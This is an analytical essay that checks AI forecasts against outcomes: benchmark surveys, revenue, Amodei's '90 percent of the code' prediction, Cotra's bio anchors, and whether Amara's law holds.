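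Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the group's revision but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the report should have surprised nobody, since Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. He also points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate can shift the forecast date a lot.

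Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, gave a starker warning the same month. Forbes Australia reported that he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz writes that in a later conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said a takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Christiano was describing a danger, and "high risk" gives no probability that could be scored. But AI could hardly take over without being far more capable than the medium-run view expects.

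A slowdown in AI development would also affect the forecasts. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on there being no substantial slowdown. If there is one, and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

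## Which forecasts were too high and which too low

Among AI forecasts that have come due, groups asked for numerical forecasts mostly underestimated what AI models would soon be able to do, while predictions that individuals chose to make in public were mostly too optimistic. The first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate technology in the short run, is therefore wrong for most surveyed forecasts of AI's abilities, though it fits some forecasts of its effects. There is too little evidence to confirm the second half, that people underestimate technology in the long run.

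### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked 421 people about a year ahead to forecast the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through the newsletter and the social network X, so they already followed the subject closely. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years earlier than the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the answers, gives the median forecasts and the results:

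| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
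| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was far too low. Some forecasters had expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others had not extended the existing trend.

Of the forecasts that were too low, the revenue forecast was the furthest off. Its starting value was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

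Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those probabilities have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

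People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate over a year or two as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Predictions that people chose to make

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, collects AI predictions each year and checks the old ones. Of the eleven checked predictions about 2025 on her list, eight were too high and one, her own, was too low. Another was partly right, and Marcus correctly predicted that no model would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks.

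Some of the failed forecasts were close. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI solved one the following September. Another expected the best score on Humanity's Last Exam to reach 75% by the end of 2025. It was 37.2% then, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74% eleven months later. Other forecasts were much further off, such as one that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

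AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Two of the four that failed are also on Taylor's list, so the two tallies are not independent.

The site also counts a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as a failure. Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site judges the forecast by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not how well the software could read scans.

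### "90 percent of the code"

Whether Dario Amodei's best-known short-term prediction was right depends heavily on how it is measured. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, without saying whose code he meant, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

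The six months ended in September 2025. In October, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was not yet true even at Anthropic. Taylor marked it false "in the relevant sense", and readers argued about whether to count lines of code, since a simple script can produce any number of useless ones. According to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), published a year after the prediction, AI probably did write 90% of new lines, but the original remark was too facile.

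Anthropic's stock-market listing documents later stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the documents don't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. At Anthropic, then, the prediction came true between one month and one year late.

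The forecast has not come true everywhere. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that the share of Google's code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026. Airbnb put its share at 60%, and the property company Compass put its own at 30 to 40%, though some companies count all code that AI helped with.

Anthropic still needs programmers, too. The company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before, so writing code was evidently not the main limit on progress.

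### Todd's review of the last 18 months

In October 2026, Todd found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's coding prediction fits this rule even if it came true as late as September 2026, 18 months after he made it.

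Revenue again grew faster than people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which was too optimistic about most measures, forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

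Todd's five formal forecasts are too few to prove much. Three of the results fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too low. If Todd meant those ranges to contain the result half the time, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks of its members, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have done about as well. The panel's low forecasts are better evidence of underestimation because hundreds of people made the same error. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, while a forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

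The favourable verdict on company leaders depends on which of their statements one counts. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, recalls that Amodei said in August 2023 that AGI would come in two to three years, a period that ended in August 2026. If Todd's rule also applied to long forecasts, "two to three years" could mean up to nine years, and nobody could call the prediction wrong until 2032.

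Forecasts about AI taking over jobs have been less accurate. In April 2025 Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, expected companies to have AI employees within a year, with their own memories, roles and passwords. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called this "dead wrong" on the anniversary. It also said Amodei's coding prediction had "failed utterly", five months before the month given in Anthropic's filing.

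### Why the tallies disagree

Most of the disagreement probably comes from whose forecasts are counted. Suppose AI first does some task in 2027, and that of 100 people, 20 had expected it in 2025 and 80 in 2035. The median in a survey of all 100 would be 2035, eight years too late. A list of public predictions about 2025 would include only the 20 who expected it that year, and all of them would be two years too early. Both tallies would be accurate, but only the survey would show what most people thought.

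Taylor acknowledges this selection effect, noting that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Someone who thinks nothing much will happen next year has little reason to announce it, but surveys include that person's answer too.

The two kinds of tally also cover different subjects. Survey organisers like benchmarks because they are easy to resolve, while public predictions are more often about AGI or the end of some profession. A list with only "true" and "false" also marks near misses as false. This happened to the person who gave a 60% chance of a Millennium solution in 2025, which was less than a year too early. The AI researchers whose median date was 2054 were 28 years too late, but their forecast does not appear on the list for 2025.

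### Why 2% can be close to 40%

Some forecasters, including Todd, also underestimated benchmark scores because they treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, even though the first doubles the score.

METR's formula for the time horizon h shows the mistake when rearranged to give the odds of success on tasks of length t:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^k.

If k is 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds. Raising a probability from 2% to 4% changes the odds from 1:49 to 1:24, and raising it from 10% to 20% changes them from 1:9 to 1:4. Both changes are a little more than a doubling. Going from 10% to 12% improves the odds by less than a quarter.

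The table shows results over time on a benchmark whose tasks are all the same length. A forecaster who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, might expect every later rise to be two percentage points.

| Doublings of the horizon | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 16% |

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their scores do not follow this curve exactly. But a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will nearly always underestimate future scores on a test where models have only just begun to score.

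The curve explains only part of the expert panel's error on FrontierMath, because the panel also missed a large acceleration. The best score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025, so the odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled. At that pace, the score would have reached 75% in late 2027, three years before the panel's date. Instead it reached 94% by September 2026, so the odds doubled more than four times in nine months.

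### A long-range forecast that already looks late

A wrong growth rate causes even larger errors over decades. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon companies could afford it. Her estimated dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions were good, including those about spending and the price of computing, but the final date was about twenty years too late.

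The main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency actually rose roughly threefold each year. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by 30%, effective computation grows 4.7-fold a year. It would then take about nine years to reach a million times today's level, if that is what AGI needs. With threefold algorithmic gains, effective computation grows 10.8-fold a year and reaches that level in less than six years.

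Cotra relied mostly on a study of six image-recognition models. Researchers had already found many of the easy improvements for that task, but many remained to be found for the most advanced models. Cotra said at the time that this was the part of the forecast she had researched least. By 2022 she had moved her date to 2040. She finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

AGI has not arrived, however, so the twenty-year error is itself a forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median date of 2050 is still close to Cotra's original date.

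### The cases side by side

The table orders the main forecasts by lead time. "Too high" means that people expected more, or expected it sooner, than what happened.

| Forecast | Lead time | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | Use | Too high |
| Expert panel, 2025: AI helps with 4% of work hours | under 1 year | Use | Too low |
| *AI 2027*: progress during 2025 | under 1 year | Capability | Too high |
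| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: MATH score | 1 year | Capability | Too low |
| AI Digest survey: five benchmarks | 1 year | Capability | Mostly close, one much too low |
| AI Digest survey: AI companies' revenue | 1 year | Economic effect | Too low |
| Clinton, 2025: AI employees | 1 year | Use | Too high |
| 2022 tournament: hydrogen and carbon capture | 2 years | Physical technology | Too high |
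| 2022 tournament: AI benchmarks and Olympiad gold | 2 to 3 years | Capability | Too low |
| Forecast cited by the Stanford panel, 2016: wide use of self-driving cars | 4 years | Physical tasks | Too high |
| Economists, 2025–26: growth of 2.5% a year | 4 to 5 years | Economic effect | Not yet due |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | 5 years | Economic effect | Too high |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: AI builds a payment website | 5 years | Capability | Probably too low |
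| Expert panel, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | 5 years | Capability | Too low |
| Krugman, 1998: the internet's effect on the economy | 7 years | Economic effect | Too low |
| Steinhardt, 2023: AI beats most mathematicians at proofs | 7 years | Capability | Too low |
| Stanford panel, 2016: robots that handle objects at home | 9 years | Physical tasks | About right |
| Stanford panel, 2016: people keep complex reasoning | 14 years | Capability | Too low |
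| Simon, 1960: machines do any work a man can do | 20 years | Capability | Too high |
| Expert panel, 2026: AGI in 2050 | 24 years | Capability | Not yet due |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a Millennium-level problem | 30 years | Capability | Too low |
| Cotra, 2020: AGI in the 2050s | over 30 years | Capability | Not yet due |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: computing and communication | up to 33 years | Capability | About 80% right |
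| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: other fields | up to 33 years | Mostly physical technology | Too high |
| AI researchers, 2016: HLMI in 2061 | 45 years | All tasks | Not yet due |
| Computer scientists, 1972: human-level computers | up to 50 years | Capability | Too high |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low at every lead time, so lead time alone explains little. The subject explains more, since no forecast about physical tasks or physical technology was too low, while the surveys since 2021 have mostly been too low about what AI can do on a computer. The date matters too, since forecasts of AI's abilities from the 1960s and 1970s were far too high.

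### The short run

The surveyed forecasts of AI's abilities since 2021 mostly contradict the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate technology in the short run. The AI Digest respondents were among the most optimistic people surveyed, and their forecasts were the most accurate. *AI 2027* was even more optimistic, and it did overestimate progress.

These results come from a few years of unusually fast progress and largely concern mathematics and programming, so they don't show that people always underestimate AI in the short run. But they are enough to reject the law as a rule for lowering such forecasts. Lowering the expert panel's FrontierMath forecast because "people overestimate the short run" would have made it less accurate.

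Amara's law does describe many public predictions. A reader can reasonably expect a bold claim in an interview to come true late, if at all. But the law fits these predictions partly because cautious people rarely make the news, and the predictions are weak evidence of what most people believe.

### The long run

It is harder to judge whether technology is underestimated in the long run, because forecasts that underestimate progress are settled first. For example, 100 forecasts made in 2024 might each name 2050 as the date of some event, with half of them too early and half too late. By the end of 2026, only a few of the events would have happened, all long before 2050. Anyone scoring the forecasts then would find only underestimates, even though the group was unbiased, because the overestimates can't be identified until 2050 has passed.

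The Millennium forecast, for example, can be read as evidence both for and against the law. AI researchers' median date of 2054 was 28 years too late, which seems to strongly support the second half, that people underestimate technology in the long run. But that median also means they thought a solution by 2026 unlikely, so they underestimated technology in the short run too, which contradicts the first half.

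Forecasts whose dates have passed avoid this problem. Simon's twenty-year forecast and the fifty-year forecast of 1972 were far too high, as were most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts outside computing. Mullins's larger collection also showed no general tendency to underestimate the long run. The best example in support of the law is the Stanford panel, which looked fourteen years ahead but did not foresee the general-purpose models that arrived within seven years.

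According to Amara's law, the same people also make both errors, expecting too much of a technology at first and too little later. Nobody in the table has made both errors about the same thing. Early forecasts for self-driving cars were much too high, so they may yet become an example if the cars spread further than people now expect.

### Effects, not abilities

The first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate technology in the short run, can be partly defended because the law's wording covers only effects. Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists or work as an employee were too high, and AI Digest's respondents expected over three times as much public concern as there was.

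Revenue is the main evidence against this defence, because customers pay for what AI does for them. The AI Digest respondents were as enthusiastic as any group in the table but expected only about half the actual revenue. The expert panel also slightly underestimated the use of AI at work. Counting only jobs and productivity, where the effects are still small, wouldn't support the defence either, because, as Todd notes, most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

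Dwarkesh Patel wrote in December 2025 that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. The claim about impressiveness has held up well, and even most optimists underestimated progress in mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support his remark but offers revenue as a possible counterexample. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already at $100 billion in July 2026.

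Other measures of usefulness support him. Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on everyday research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes competent newcomers, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the projected tasks are three or four times as long as those Naam calculates. A forecaster could therefore predict a benchmark score correctly and still overestimate how useful the model would be at work.

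Patel argues that the reason AI isn't more useful is that it can't yet do most of a worker's job. He calls the usual explanation, that organisations are slow to adopt new tools, "cope". Companies hire skilled immigrants who become useful almost at once, he says, and an AI with the same abilities would fit in faster because it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes.

OpenAI is a useful test of the two explanations because its staff have strong reasons to use AI and already use it heavily. In October 2026, its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. Slow adoption can hardly explain those failures. It is a better explanation at firms that use AI only a little. Even with a perfect model, a hospital would face delays that OpenAI does not.
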